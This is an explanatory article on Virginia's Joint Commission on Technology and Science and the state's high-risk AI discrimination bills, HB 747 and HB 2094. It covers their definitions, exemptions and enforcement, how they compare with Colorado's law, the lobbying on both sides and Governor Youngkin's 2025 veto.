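# Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science and the state's high-risk AI bills

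## The Commission and its 2024 study of AI

The Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) is a permanent research and advisory agency of Virginia's legislature, the General Assembly. Twelve legislators sit on it, and two full-time staff run its research. Between July and December 2024, the Commission reviewed a group of bills on artificial intelligence. One of them, HB 747, would have regulated private-sector "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. The General Assembly passed a successor, HB 2094, in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

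### An agency that can only advise

The General Assembly created the Commission in 1997. Under the Code of Virginia's *§ 30-85. Commission established; powers and duties*, its job is to encourage technology and science in the state and to help develop "sound public policies" for them. It evaluates existing and proposed laws, advises the legislature, the governor and state agencies, consults outsiders, makes recommendations and reports once a year. Its listed powers do not include making law, so a recommendation has no legal force until a legislator introduces it as a bill, both chambers pass it and it survives any veto.

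The Speaker of the House of Delegates appoints seven delegates to the Commission, and the Senate's Rules Committee appoints five senators, according to the Code of Virginia's *§ 30-86. Membership*. All twelve members are sitting legislators, so the people who hear the evidence can also be patrons, Virginia's word for legislators who sponsor bills. In 2024, two members were patrons of AI bills that the Commission was reviewing. This gave the Commission's advice a direct route into the legislature, but it also meant the advice was not fully independent.

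For years the Commission relied on staff from the Division of Legislative Services, which serves the whole legislature. The Commission's chair, Delegate C.E. Cliff Hayes Jr., changed this with HB 1199, which lets the Commission hire its own executive director and other staff. The House passed the bill 68–31 and the Senate 39–0, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB1199* (2024), and it took effect on July 1, 2024. Legislators also nearly doubled the Commission's funding. The Virginia State Budget's *Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2024) lists $232,887 a year for fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and the state budget for the next two years provides $456,028 a year.

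Jodi Kuhn became executive director in September 2024, and Kira Allmann started as policy analyst in November. That month Kuhn asked for two more positions, citing five other commissions that had between 3 and 11 staff, and the members supported the request, according to JCOTS's *Annual Report of Activities* (2024). Nearly two years later, Allmann told Hendrix (2026), in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*, that she and Kuhn were still the only full-time staff, with fellows and interns helping between sessions.

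Topics reach this small office in several ways. The General Assembly can order a study by passing a Section 1 bill, which gives a one-time instruction and does not become part of the permanent Code. More often, a bill arrives by letter. For 2026, JCOTS listed eight bills sent by letter and one Section 1 bill. Members can also add a topic themselves, as Hayes did in May 2024 with a bill on addictive social media feeds. That bill, which appears in JCOTS's *Meeting Summary* (2024) for that month, had been continued by a House committee, meaning it was held over to the next year's session without being passed or rejected. Bills that come for study have often stalled or failed. Allmann told Hendrix that a failed bill usually comes to the Commission because its patron wants to see the options before trying again.

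### The terms, by way of a loan application

Most of the terms used in Virginia's AI debate come from the bills. For example, a bank might buy software that scores loan applicants. The company that built the software, or that later modifies it substantially, is the *developer*. The bank, which uses it to make decisions about people, is the *deployer*. Granting or refusing a loan is a *consequential decision*, meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to something such as credit, a job, housing, education or health care. The software is a *high-risk AI system* if its makers intend the score to settle that decision or weigh heavily in it. The bank's spell checker is not a high-risk system, however sophisticated, because no customer's loan depends on it.

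If the software marks applicants down for living in certain zip codes, and those zip codes correlate with race, the bank may turn away Black applicants even though nobody entered anyone's race. The bills call such unequal treatment of a protected group *algorithmic discrimination* when it is unlawful. One of the main safeguards is an *impact assessment*, a written review of the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards that the deployer completes before using the system and updates later. For risk management more generally, the drafters relied on the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), a voluntary standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An organization that follows it assigns responsibility for an AI system, identifies the system's purpose and whom it could harm, measures those risks and then manages them.

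### From deepfakes to a study order

The Commission had done little on AI before 2024. Its 2023 work plan, set out in JCOTS's *2023 Final Report*, covered ransomware, children's data, health disparities and unwanted sales calls. In August 2023 members also heard from Adobe, the image-verification company Truepic and the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, about ways to show whether a picture or video is authentic. By October Senator Adam Ebbin had asked staff to research deepfakes and generative AI, with campaign advertising and consumer protection in mind. Staff presented preliminary findings and a short list of points to consider when drafting legislation, and members asked for more research. None of this work covered software that scores applicants for loans or jobs.

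Two proposals in the 2024 session would have formally assigned the Commission work on AI. The broader one was the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Joint Resolution No. 14* (2024), from Senator Suhas Subramanyam, which called for a broad study of AI's risks and opportunities, including deepfakes, discrimination and better government services. The Senate's finance committee voted 15 to 0 to continue it to 2025, and it died in committee.

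The other was SB 487, by Senator Lashrecse Aird. The Senate's version would have required public bodies to assess AI systems before and after putting them into use, and would have set up a separate Commission on Artificial Intelligence until July 2027. Officials estimated that it would cost $200,000 a year for the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA), which sets the rules for AI in state agencies, plus about $22,000 a year to pay the commission's members. The version that passed required only a study, at no estimated cost.

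Youngkin approved the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2024) on April 8, 2024. It required the Commission to analyze how public bodies use AI and to examine policies for buying, running and reassessing such systems without unlawful discrimination. The Commission also had to assess whether the state needed a separate AI body, and to report to four committee chairs by December 1. The act covered only government use of AI, but the study expanded to private companies in July, when staff added HB 747 to the work plan, according to JCOTS's *Meeting Summary* (2024) for the full Commission's session that month. The bill's patron was Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, by then a member of the Commission.

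### Two bills, one instruction to merge them

Ebbin chaired the AI subcommittee that did the detailed work. Its other members were Aird, Maldonado and Delegate Anne Ferrell Tata, and two of the four had their own bills under review. JCOTS's *Meeting Summary* (2024) for the subcommittee's first session, on July 17, lists six bills for review: SB 487, HB 747, two by Delegate Jackie Glass on police use of AI and surveillance technology (HB 249 and HB 251), one on the use of synthetic media in fraud and defamation (HB 697), and one requiring disclosure when AI imitates a real person (SB 164). Members also discussed borrowing the European Union's definition of AI.

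On September 3 the subcommittee turned to the two broad bills. Gates Palissery, a doctoral student who had spent the summer as a policy fellow in Aird's office, compared them with laws and bills in Colorado, Connecticut and Maryland. Members then discussed the penalties in HB 747, under which the attorney general could seek between $1,000 and $10,000 from anyone who willfully broke its rules. Aird asked for a fuller bill on public bodies, focused on state rather than local government. She also said a new AI commission might duplicate the work of the existing one. JCOTS's *Meeting Summary* (2024) for the day records the opposing suggestion that a new body could include citizen members with expertise. Ebbin closed by directing staff to work with Aird and Maldonado on language merging HB 747 and SB 487.

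The merger apparently never happened. When the subcommittee met again on September 16, Aird and Maldonado presented separate drafts, and the bills remained separate from then on. The JCOTS annual report does not record a decision to abandon the merger or a reason for abandoning it. The drafts did cover different groups, as Aird's would bind public bodies and Maldonado's would bind companies that build and use AI across every industry.

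Of the objectors to Aird's draft, local governments had the most at stake. At the September 16 hearing, the Virginia Association of Counties objected to centralized AI policy, the loss of local autonomy and higher compliance costs (VACo, 2024). In a letter two days later, the first of its three points was a request for local representation on the state's AI work group. The association also asked for state incentives and training, and for counties to be free to use lower-risk AI as they saw fit (VACo, 2024). Other speakers said that an agency may run hundreds of software products and that vendors do not always disclose which ones contain AI, so even an inventory could be a heavy burden. Aird answered that her draft covered only high-risk systems and exempted basic productivity tools.

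Bob Osmond, the state's chief information officer and head of VITA, told the hearing that he supported sorting AI systems by risk but knew of no executive-branch agency that was developing a high-risk one. His answer did not establish how many agencies were buying or using such systems from outside vendors, which is more common than developing them and was what worried the counties.

On October 7 Aird told the subcommittee that her bill would at first apply only to state-level bodies and would extend to local governments once a working framework existed. This gave the counties a good part of what they wanted. Maldonado was still revising HB 747 and promised developers a limited chance to correct violations before penalties applied.

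### The November 2024 report

The written study that SB 487 had ordered came out in November as *Artificial Intelligence: Policy and Practice*. Its author was Palissery, by then a consultant to the Commission, who was completing a doctorate in translational biology, medicine and health at Virginia Tech. She had spent the summer in the office of SB 487's patron through a state program that places young scientists in legislative offices for twelve weeks. Because the Commission's own staff had only just arrived, she was a natural choice for getting the study done quickly, but a legislature that wanted distance from the bill would have chosen someone else.

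Palissery (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed existing policy. She summarized federal guidance, including the NIST framework and President Biden's executive order on AI, then laws in Colorado, Maryland and Utah and a task force report from Vermont, and finally Virginia's own rules and pending bills. An appendix collects definitions of AI from around the world. The survey is useful for learning what other governments had tried by late 2024, but it gives less detail on the first thing the law asked for. Palissery described the rules for AI in Virginia's government but, apart from a short passage on facial recognition and a pretrial risk tool, hardly any of the systems in use there, so the survey does not show how many agencies relied on AI to make decisions about people.

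The opening chapter explains how AI works. Palissery wrote that generative AI "cannot use logic or reason through queries" and treated AI with general, human-like abilities as wholly theoretical. This 2024 account is now out of date, as current models do reason through difficult problems. She based her case for regulation instead on the way a system inherits the gaps in its training data. In her example, a program learns to recognize dogs from photographs of golden retrievers alone, then mistakes a corgi, with its pointed ears, for a cat. A lender's software trained on a narrow set of past borrowers could misjudge a new applicant for the same reason, and greater ability elsewhere would not by itself fix the data.

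She ended with four recommendations.

1. **Write VITA's AI policy into law.** VITA had adopted standards for state agencies in June 2024, but it could change them at will. A statute would fix a minimum for all public bodies that later revisions could not lower. Palissery suggested matching VITA's approval process to the NIST framework, since that already had national acceptance.

2. **Set up an advisory committee on AI.** Legislators, outside experts and the state's chief information officer would follow the technology and propose legislation as it changed. This was her answer to the question of a separate AI commission: a lighter body, which would share resources with VITA and the governor's AI task force.

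3. **Regulate AI in both the public and the private sector, according to risk.** Palissery named HB 747 and SB 487 as bills with language for the purpose. Sorting by risk would spare spam filters and spell checkers while requiring human oversight of, for instance, an algorithm that decides who receives public benefits. She added that software companies are not always open about the AI in their products, a problem for consumers and for agencies alike.

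4. **Require consent before companies use personal data.** Virginia's privacy law lets people opt out of certain uses of their data. Many do not know they have the right, or cannot easily exercise it. Under an opt-in rule a company would need explicit, informed consent first. Palissery said no state with a privacy law had gone that far.

Each of the four begins with "The General Assembly may wish to consider", and the executive summary describes them as options, so the report on its own commits the Commission to very little. It also came too late to have prompted the bills, since Aird and Maldonado had been redrafting theirs since September.

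### What the Commission endorsed

The Commission made its commitments by vote on December 3, 2024. That day Kuhn presented the report's recommendations to the subcommittee, and Aird and Maldonado then presented their latest drafts. Aird's was ready, but Maldonado said that hers was still changing in response to comments, so members would vote on it in concept. The subcommittee unanimously approved both on those terms and sent them to the full Commission, which met the same day.

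The full Commission endorsed the redrafted SB 487, on high-risk AI in public bodies, but endorsed HB 747, on high-risk AI in the private sector, only in concept. Among the other AI bills, it fully endorsed SB 164 and endorsed HB 697 in concept. Ebbin did not bring the two police bills forward. The JCOTS annual report does not record a tally for these votes or a separate vote on Palissery's four recommendations.

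In a list of its endorsed bills, JCOTS explained that a recommended bill had reached members essentially finished, with any further changes serving only to keep it consistent with other legislation. A bill recommended "in concept" was a draft "still actively being modified." The Commission therefore endorsed a high-risk AI bill for government, but only the idea of a second one for business, which did not yet have a final text.

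The public-sector proposal returned in January 2025 as the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2046* (2025). Its eight patrons included Maldonado and another Commission member, Delegate Bonita Anthony. Maldonado's private-sector draft became HB 2094.

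## The two high-risk AI bills: HB 747 and HB 2094

Delegate Maldonado's two bills, HB 747 in 2024 and HB 2094 in 2025, would have required companies to check high-risk AI systems for discrimination before using them. HB 2094 also defined how much a decision had to depend on AI before any duty applied. Much of the argument over the bill was about that definition, because many companies use software to advise on decisions that a person then makes.

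### HB 747

As introduced in January 2024, the Virginia General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024) applied to AI meant to make, or be a "controlling factor" in, decisions about credit, criminal justice, education, employment, health care, housing or insurance. A developer had to tell each deployer what the system was for, how the developer had evaluated it and where it might discriminate. A deployer had to use reasonable care to avoid foreseeable discrimination and run a risk-management program at least as strict as the NIST framework. It had to complete an impact assessment before first using the system and within 90 days of any significant update. It also had to notify each person the system made a decision about.

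As introduced, HB 747 would have required any company offering a new generative AI system in Virginia to have an impact assessment for it, even if the system had nothing to do with jobs or loans. A House committee removed this requirement in a substitute text of February 5, 2024. The substitute, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-risk Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024), also added a definition of "consumer" that excluded people acting in a "commercial or employment context", wording that reappeared in HB 2094. The committee continued the bill to 2025 by voice vote the same day, according to LegiScan's *VA HB747*, and it did not advance further under that number.

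Only the attorney general could have enforced HB 747, with penalties of up to $1,000 for an ordinary violation and up to $10,000 for a willful one. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *2024 Session Fiscal Impact Statement* (2024) estimated that enforcement would require two attorneys, an investigator and a paralegal, and cost $559,708 a year. The department's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) gave a lower estimate for HB 2094 of $425,475 for three staff. Either team would have been small for a law covering employers, landlords and colleges across the state.

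### What HB 2094 counted as high-risk

The enrolled text, meaning the version that both chambers passed, is the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025). It covered nine kinds of decision:

- parole, probation, pardons and other release from incarceration or court supervision
- education
- access to employment
- lending and other financial services
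- health care
- housing
- insurance
- marital status
- legal services

The bill did not treat government bodies as deployers, so a parole board using such software would have had no duties under it.

Under HB 2094, a system was high-risk if it was "specifically intended to autonomously make, or be a substantial factor in making," one of these decisions. An AI output was a substantial factor only if it could change the outcome and was the "principal basis" for the decision. It was the principal basis if the company acted on it without any human involvement, such as a review, or without "meaningful consideration by a human." This definition is narrower than the phrase "substantial factor" suggests. The phrase sounds broader than HB 747's "controlling factor" because a score can weigh heavily in a decision that a person makes.

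The "or" makes this last definition ambiguous. If both had to be missing, one click by an employee would have taken the system outside the bill, but if the lack of either was enough, a click made without thought would not have. Courts were to read the bill's consumer protections broadly and its exemptions narrowly, which favors the second reading. On either reading, the bill did not cover a decision to which a person gave real thought.

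Both bills exempted AI intended to perform a "narrow procedural task", improve work a person had already completed, detect patterns in decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment. HB 747 exempted pattern detection only if the tool was not meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper review, a condition that HB 2094 dropped. HB 2094 also listed 19 exempt technologies, including calculators, spell checkers, self-driving vehicle technology, and chatbots whose usage policy prohibits discriminatory or unlawful content.

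### What developers and deployers owed

Both developers and deployers had to use a "reasonable duty of care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer could not supply a high-risk system without documents explaining the system's intended uses and known limitations, how the developer had tested its performance, what the developer had done to reduce the risk of discrimination, and how a person should use and monitor the system. The developer also had to pass on, where feasible, the information a deployer needed for an impact assessment. It had 90 days to update these documents after a substantial modification. If a high-risk system generated images, audio or video, the developer generally had to make the output identifiable as synthetic.

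The deployer had more duties. It needed a risk-management program that specified principles, processes and personnel and was reasonable in light of the NIST framework or a comparable standard. It also had to complete an impact assessment before first using the system, and again before using a significantly updated version to make decisions. Each assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its input data and outputs, the known risks of discrimination and the steps taken against them, and the system's validity and reliability. The deployer had to keep the records, including the raw data from its evaluations, for at least three years after it stopped using the system.

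When a deployer used a high-risk system to interact with someone, it had to explain in plain language what the system measured and how this related to the decision about them. If the decision went against the person and was based on personal data they had not directly provided, the deployer also had to give its main reasons, let the person correct inaccurate data and offer an appeal. The appeal had to allow for human review where that was "technically reasonable and practicable". A deployer could refuse an appeal that was not in the person's best interest, for example because delay might endanger their life.

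### Exemptions, safe harbors and enforcement

Banks, insurers and some health care organizations could avoid most of these requirements. The bill treated a bank, credit union or mortgage lender as compliant if it was subject to a regulator's published guidance or rules on high-risk AI, so a bank that scores loan applicants might have had no new duties to them. Insurers under state supervision were exempt on similar grounds. So were telehealth providers, along with organizations covered by the federal health privacy law when their AI made recommendations that a health care provider had to act on. A company claiming an exemption had to prove that it qualified.

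The bill also contained several safe harbors, rules that protect a company if it has taken certain steps. A company that met the bill's detailed requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, although the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. Systems that conformed to the NIST framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework were presumed to meet the related requirements. A company could also use an impact assessment written for another law if it was reasonably similar to the one the bill required.

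Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, and individuals could not sue under it. The attorney general could demand documents, but a company could withhold trade secrets if it said it was doing so. Before suing, the attorney general had to consult the company about whether it could fix the violation, and could then give it 45 days to do so. A company that discovered its own violation had a defense if it fixed the problem and reported it within 45 days, and was otherwise in compliance. The penalties were the same as in HB 747, and each violation counted separately.

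The duties were to begin on July 1, 2026. Complying with them would not have protected a company from claims under existing law, so a rejected job applicant could still have sued for discrimination.

### A hiring example

Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applications from 0 to 100. The vendor designed it to reject every application below 60 automatically, and nobody reads those applications. The software is high-risk because it makes decisions about access to employment by itself. The vendor must give the employer the documentation described above. The employer must have a risk-management program and an impact assessment before the software rejects anyone.

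Applicants get little protection. The employer must give notice when it uses the system "to interact with a consumer", and a program that scores résumés in the background may never interact with anyone. The rights to reasons, correction and appeal depend on where the data came from. An applicant has all three if the software also used a background report bought from another company, but none if she was rejected solely on the résumé she submitted.

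Now suppose a recruiter reads all 400 applications with the scores alongside, and sometimes picks a 65 over an 80. The score is no longer the principal basis for the decision. If the vendor designed the software for this use, the software is not high-risk and neither company has any duties under the bill, even if the scores are biased against older applicants and the recruiter usually follows them. The ranking might also be exempt as a preparatory task.

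Many real cases would fall in between. A recruiter who opens only the top 20 of 400 applications has not considered the other 380, so the software has in effect decided those. If a recruiter approves the whole ranking with one click, the ambiguity over "or" arises again.

The law firm Alston & Bird pointed out that a system might not be high-risk in Virginia if its developer had not intended it for a high-risk purpose, even if a deployer used it for one. A vendor could therefore sell its product as an aid to recruiters and argue that the bill did not apply, even though some customers let it reject applicants automatically.

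It is also unclear whether the bill covered job applicants. A consequential decision had to affect a "consumer", and the bill's definition of that term excluded anyone acting in an employment context. Law360's *Virginia AI Bills Could Serve As Nationwide Model*, written about drafts with the same wording, interpreted this as excluding employees. But the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that the bill listed "access to employment" among its consequential decisions, which suggests that applicants were covered. This seems the better reading, since otherwise the entry on employment would have protected almost nobody. The bill probably did not cover current employees, such as someone facing a dismissal recommended by software.

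### How it compared with Colorado's law

HB 2094 followed the model of Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. If Youngkin had signed HB 2094, Virginia would have been the second state with a comprehensive law on discrimination by high-risk AI, according to WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025).

The biggest difference between the two states was in what made a system high-risk. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a high-risk system as one that "when deployed, makes, or is a substantial factor in making" a consequential decision. The definition therefore depended on what the system did in use, regardless of what its developer had intended. The duty of care was much the same in both states. Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a Colorado duty of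 reasonable care for developers, with a presumption in favor of those who followed the act's requirements. However, Colorado required more frequent impact assessments from deployers, every year and after modifications, as HR Dive reported.

| | Virginia's HB 2094 | Colorado's 2024 act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI specifically intended to make the decision or to be its principal basis | AI that makes the decision, or is a substantial factor in it, when deployed |
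| Duty of care | Reasonable care, presumed if the company met the bill's requirements | Largely the same |
| Impact assessments | Before first use and before a significant update makes decisions | Every year and within 90 days of a modification |
| Reporting to the attorney general | Only on demand, in an investigation | Direct reporting required |
| Public disclosure | Summary of how the deployer manages discrimination risk | Statement of the AI systems in use and the information they collect |
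| Exempt tasks | Four kinds | Two kinds: narrow procedural tasks and detecting decision patterns |

Some accounts overstate the difference on public disclosure. The Transparency Coalition's *Victory in Virginia* (2025) quotes Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, as saying that Virginia did not require public disclosures. The enrolled bill did require deployers to make a "clear and readily available" statement about how they managed the risk of discrimination. It did not require them to list their high-risk systems, although HB 747 had originally required a list by type.

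Virginia added parole and marital status to the decisions Colorado covered but left out government services such as Medicaid and food assistance.

### Was it too narrow to matter?

Consumer groups that wanted AI regulation opposed HB 2094. In a letter to a Senate committee on February 11, 2025, Consumer Reports (2025) asked for changes to most of its main provisions. The letter gave examples of hiring software failures. One résumé screener had identified having played high school lacrosse and being named Jared as the best predictors of job performance. Another tool gave high marks for English proficiency to someone who had answered entirely in German.

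The group's main objection was that companies would decide for themselves whether the rules applied, by judging whether an AI output was the principal basis for their decisions. Companies that decided it was not would also avoid the disclosure rules, so the attorney general would have trouble finding out that they were wrong. The letter predates the Senate committee's revisions, but the enrolled text kept the wording on intention and principal basis.

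Some evidence already supported this concern. New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools, had used a similar definition of "substantial factor". According to Consumer Reports, researchers at Cornell University found that very few employers were complying and blamed the definition in part. Virginia's attorney general would have been able to demand records only with reasonable cause to believe that a company was breaking the law.

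Consumer Reports also criticized the duty of care. Ordinary civil rights laws prohibit discrimination outright, whereas HB 2094 required only reasonable care. It presumed that a company had taken such care if the paperwork was complete, even if discrimination had occurred. The group wanted the bill to ban discriminatory tools or, failing that, to drop the presumption.

Five days later, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and the Consumer Federation of America jointly asked senators for eight changes, including protection for workers and a right for individuals to sue. After the veto, EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) called the bill "almost meaningless in practice".

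Maldonado defended the bill as a compromise. She told the Senate committee on February 12 that she had worked with dozens of stakeholders for over a year, and that each had got some of what they wanted, but not all (Andrews, *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*). Adam Cappio of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that supported the bill, praised its broad definition of algorithmic discrimination and said that companies would know exactly what they had to do because the bill named the NIST and ISO standards. He conceded that it might put too much of the burden on deployers, but said "no bill is perfect". His colleague Jai Jaisimha liked the rule that let companies reuse assessments written for other laws, because it saved them paperwork.

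These replies do not answer the objection about the trigger. A broad definition of discrimination helps people only if the bill covers the system used to judge them, and it did not cover systems that advised an attentive human. Still, "almost meaningless" goes too far. The bill would have covered software that rejected applicants without human review, and its users would have had to examine it for discrimination and keep records that the attorney general could demand. The bill's effect would have depended on how many companies let software decide in this way, and neither side offered a figure for Virginia. The bill would also have given those companies a reason to put a person back into the process, which could have led to more careful decisions or just to more people approving the software's decisions without scrutiny.

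### What became of the Colorado act

Colorado's law never took effect either. Legislators moved its start date from February to June 30, 2026, one day before HB 2094 would have taken effect. In the meantime, the Colorado law drew industry criticism and a federal lawsuit. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce it that summer while a replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

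Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulating AI, which led to a bipartisan legislative committee whose recommendations the new law follows. The new law drops the requirement for impact assessments. It also removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Both were among the main provisions that HB 2094 had borrowed from Colorado.

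The remaining requirements mostly concern transparency, documentation and consumer rights. They apply when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. The attorney general must issue rules on the disclosures by that date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026).

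The new Colorado law is broader than HB 2094 in one respect. It expressly covers both job applicants and employees, according to the law firm Proskauer. Its trigger could also apply when a recruiter reads every application alongside a score, provided the score materially influences the choice. Under HB 2094, the recruiter's employer would have had no obligations to those applicants.

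## The 2025 vote, the veto and the governor's alternative

HB 2094 passed the General Assembly in just over six weeks, on narrow votes that split mostly by party. Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, 2025, and its supporters were far short of the two-thirds majorities they needed to override him. He argued that existing laws protected consumers and that his administration had set its own safeguards for AI. Those safeguards covered state agencies, not the private companies that HB 2094 addressed.

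### Six weeks in the legislature

Maldonado filed the bill on January 7, 2025. Three committees then rewrote it, each with a "substitute", meaning a complete replacement text. Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025) lists the main votes:

| Date in 2025 | Body | Action | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | House technology committee | Approved a substitute | 12–10 |
| January 31 | House Appropriations Committee | Approved a different substitute | 12–10 |
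| February 4 | Full House | Passed the bill | 51–47 |
| February 12 | Senate technology committee | Approved a third substitute | 9–3, with 3 abstentions |
| February 14 | Senate finance committee | Approved the bill | 9–4 |
| February 19 | Full Senate | Passed the bill | 21–19 |
| February 20 | Full House | Accepted the Senate's text | 52–46 |

On February 3, the House rejected the technology committee's version of the bill, adopted the Appropriations Committee's version and added amendments from Maldonado. The Senate's substitute later replaced the House text and became the enrolled bill, which reached Youngkin on March 11.

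Democrats held 51 of the 100 House seats and 21 of the 40 Senate seats. Pluribus News reported that the bill passed "along party lines", and the Senate's 21–19 vote matches the party balance. The Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) says the bill had bipartisan support. That overstates the support, but at least one Republican must have voted yes in the final House vote, because the bill received 52 votes, one more than the Democrats had.

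### Who lobbied, and what they asked for

Most of the organized pressure came from opponents. On January 27, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the House for more time to study how the bill fitted with existing Virginia law. On February 19, the day the Senate passed the bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to ask Youngkin to veto it. The Chamber argued that lawmakers should rely on existing laws first and write new rules only for harms those laws missed. It complained that the General Assembly had never checked which harms the Virginia Human Rights Act, the state's main civil rights law, already covered. The Commission had spent five months of 2024 reviewing the bill's predecessor, but the Chamber wanted a more specific legal comparison.

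The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Youngkin that HB 2094 built on the European Union's "failed regulatory model". NetChoice, a technology trade association, also compared the bill to European regulation in its own request for a veto. ALEC Action (2025), the advocacy arm of a conservative group that drafts model state laws, warned that the bill's definitions could cover nearly all modern software that uses algorithms. It also said the paperwork would protect large technology companies from smaller competitors.

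Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress, argued against the bill in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025). He called the bill well-intentioned but said it could turn Virginia "from an AI hub into a ghost town". He wanted the state to strengthen and enforce its general civil rights laws, which apply whether or not a company uses AI. He also pointed out that Colorado was already considering rolling back parts of its law, and the state repealed that law in 2026.

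Consumer groups opposed the bill for nearly the opposite reasons. EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America told senators that companies could easily escape the definitions that ALEC Action considered sweeping. Both sides had a point, because they were looking at different parts of the bill. Its definition of AI was broad. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the definition left out a passage on autonomy from the international definition it was based on. It could therefore have covered decades-old software. But the bill would have imposed duties only for high-risk systems, and its wording on what counted as high-risk favored EPIC's reading.

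The bill had fewer organized supporters. The Transparency Coalition backed it throughout. Andrews reported that representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told the Senate technology committee they supported the amended version. Maldonado described her task to Pluribus News as balancing "competing perspectives that are often diametrically opposed," and she told colleagues in February that she was open to further changes.

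### Youngkin's reasons and the replies

*Governor's Veto* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) is one page long. In it, Youngkin first stated his support for responsible AI governance. He then said his administration had met its goal of helping to launch 10,000 startups and had added thousands of technology jobs. He said HB 2094 would undermine this progress and stifle the AI industry "as it is taking off". He did not estimate how many jobs or how much investment the state would lose, or explain which of the bill's requirements would drive companies away.

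Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition took the opposite view of what growth requires, telling Andrews (2025), in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*, that society needs transparency and accountability from AI companies before it can trust the technology and get its full benefits. The comparison with Europe also looks weak. CSIS counted two obligations for developers and three for deployers in HB 2094. The EU's AI Act has nine requirements for each high-risk system, ten more for the company that provides it and four for deployers. Under the EU law, a company with ten high-risk products would have to make each one meet the technical requirements, whereas Virginia's bill regulated the company's conduct and set none for its products.

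Youngkin's point about small companies was stronger. He said the bill would be "especially onerous" for startups without large legal departments. Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination* confirms that HB 2094 had no revenue threshold or other exemption for small businesses. The U.S. Chamber reminded him that the state's consumer privacy law does have one. The Chamber also cited its own finding that 98% of small businesses use tools that are in some way AI-enabled. That figure is a poor measure of the bill's reach, since most such tools are never used to decide who gets a job or a loan.

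The Transparency Coalition replied that companies could reuse assessments done for other states' laws. This would have helped a lender operating in several states more than a startup doing its first assessment. CSIS, which otherwise considered the bill friendly to industry, had a similar worry about the bill's emphasis on deployers, many of which are small organizations. It gave the example of a public school trying to implement the highly technical, fifty-page ISO/IEC 42001 standard. The bill did not treat public schools as deployers because they are government bodies, but a small private college would have had the same difficulty.

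The governor also called the bill a "rigid framework" for a fast-moving industry. That was largely wrong about risk management. The bill gave credit for following the latest version of the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, so those requirements could change without a new vote. But the nine kinds of decision and the 19 exempt technologies were written into the bill, so legislators would have had to amend the law to add or remove one.

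Youngkin also argued, correctly, that Virginia already had many laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel. National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025) explains that a company whose hiring software discriminates can be liable under these laws, but notes that without HB 2094, Virginia law does not explicitly require impact assessments or AI risk-management programs. Existing law mostly works after the harm, when someone complains. A loan applicant whose software score fell because of her zip code could bring a discrimination claim, but she would first have to suspect that the software was the cause.

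Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress argued that it is often hard to tell whether discrimination comes from a system's training data or from the human who approves its decision. She meant this as a reason to apply the same rules with and without AI, but it is also a reason to make companies keep records, since otherwise nobody can find out which was at fault. Maldonado said in a statement after the veto that the bill would have "ensured" that AI could not be used to discriminate in housing, health care and other areas. That overstated the bill, which required reasonable care and covered only some systems.

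Youngkin opened his message by citing the safeguards he had set for AI in the executive branch. Those safeguards could not replace HB 2094 because they did not govern how a private bank or employer treats applicants.

### No realistic chance of an override

Youngkin could have returned HB 2094 with proposed amendments instead of vetoing it. He vetoed 157 bills from the 2025 session and recommended amendments to 160, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025). He could have proposed an exemption for small companies, which would have dealt with his most persuasive objection, or asked for more study. For a bill on decentralized autonomous organizations, which are businesses that run on blockchain software, he proposed replacing the new legal framework with a study by the Commission. He proposed no amendments to HB 2094, which suggests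 that he objected to the whole approach and not just to its details.

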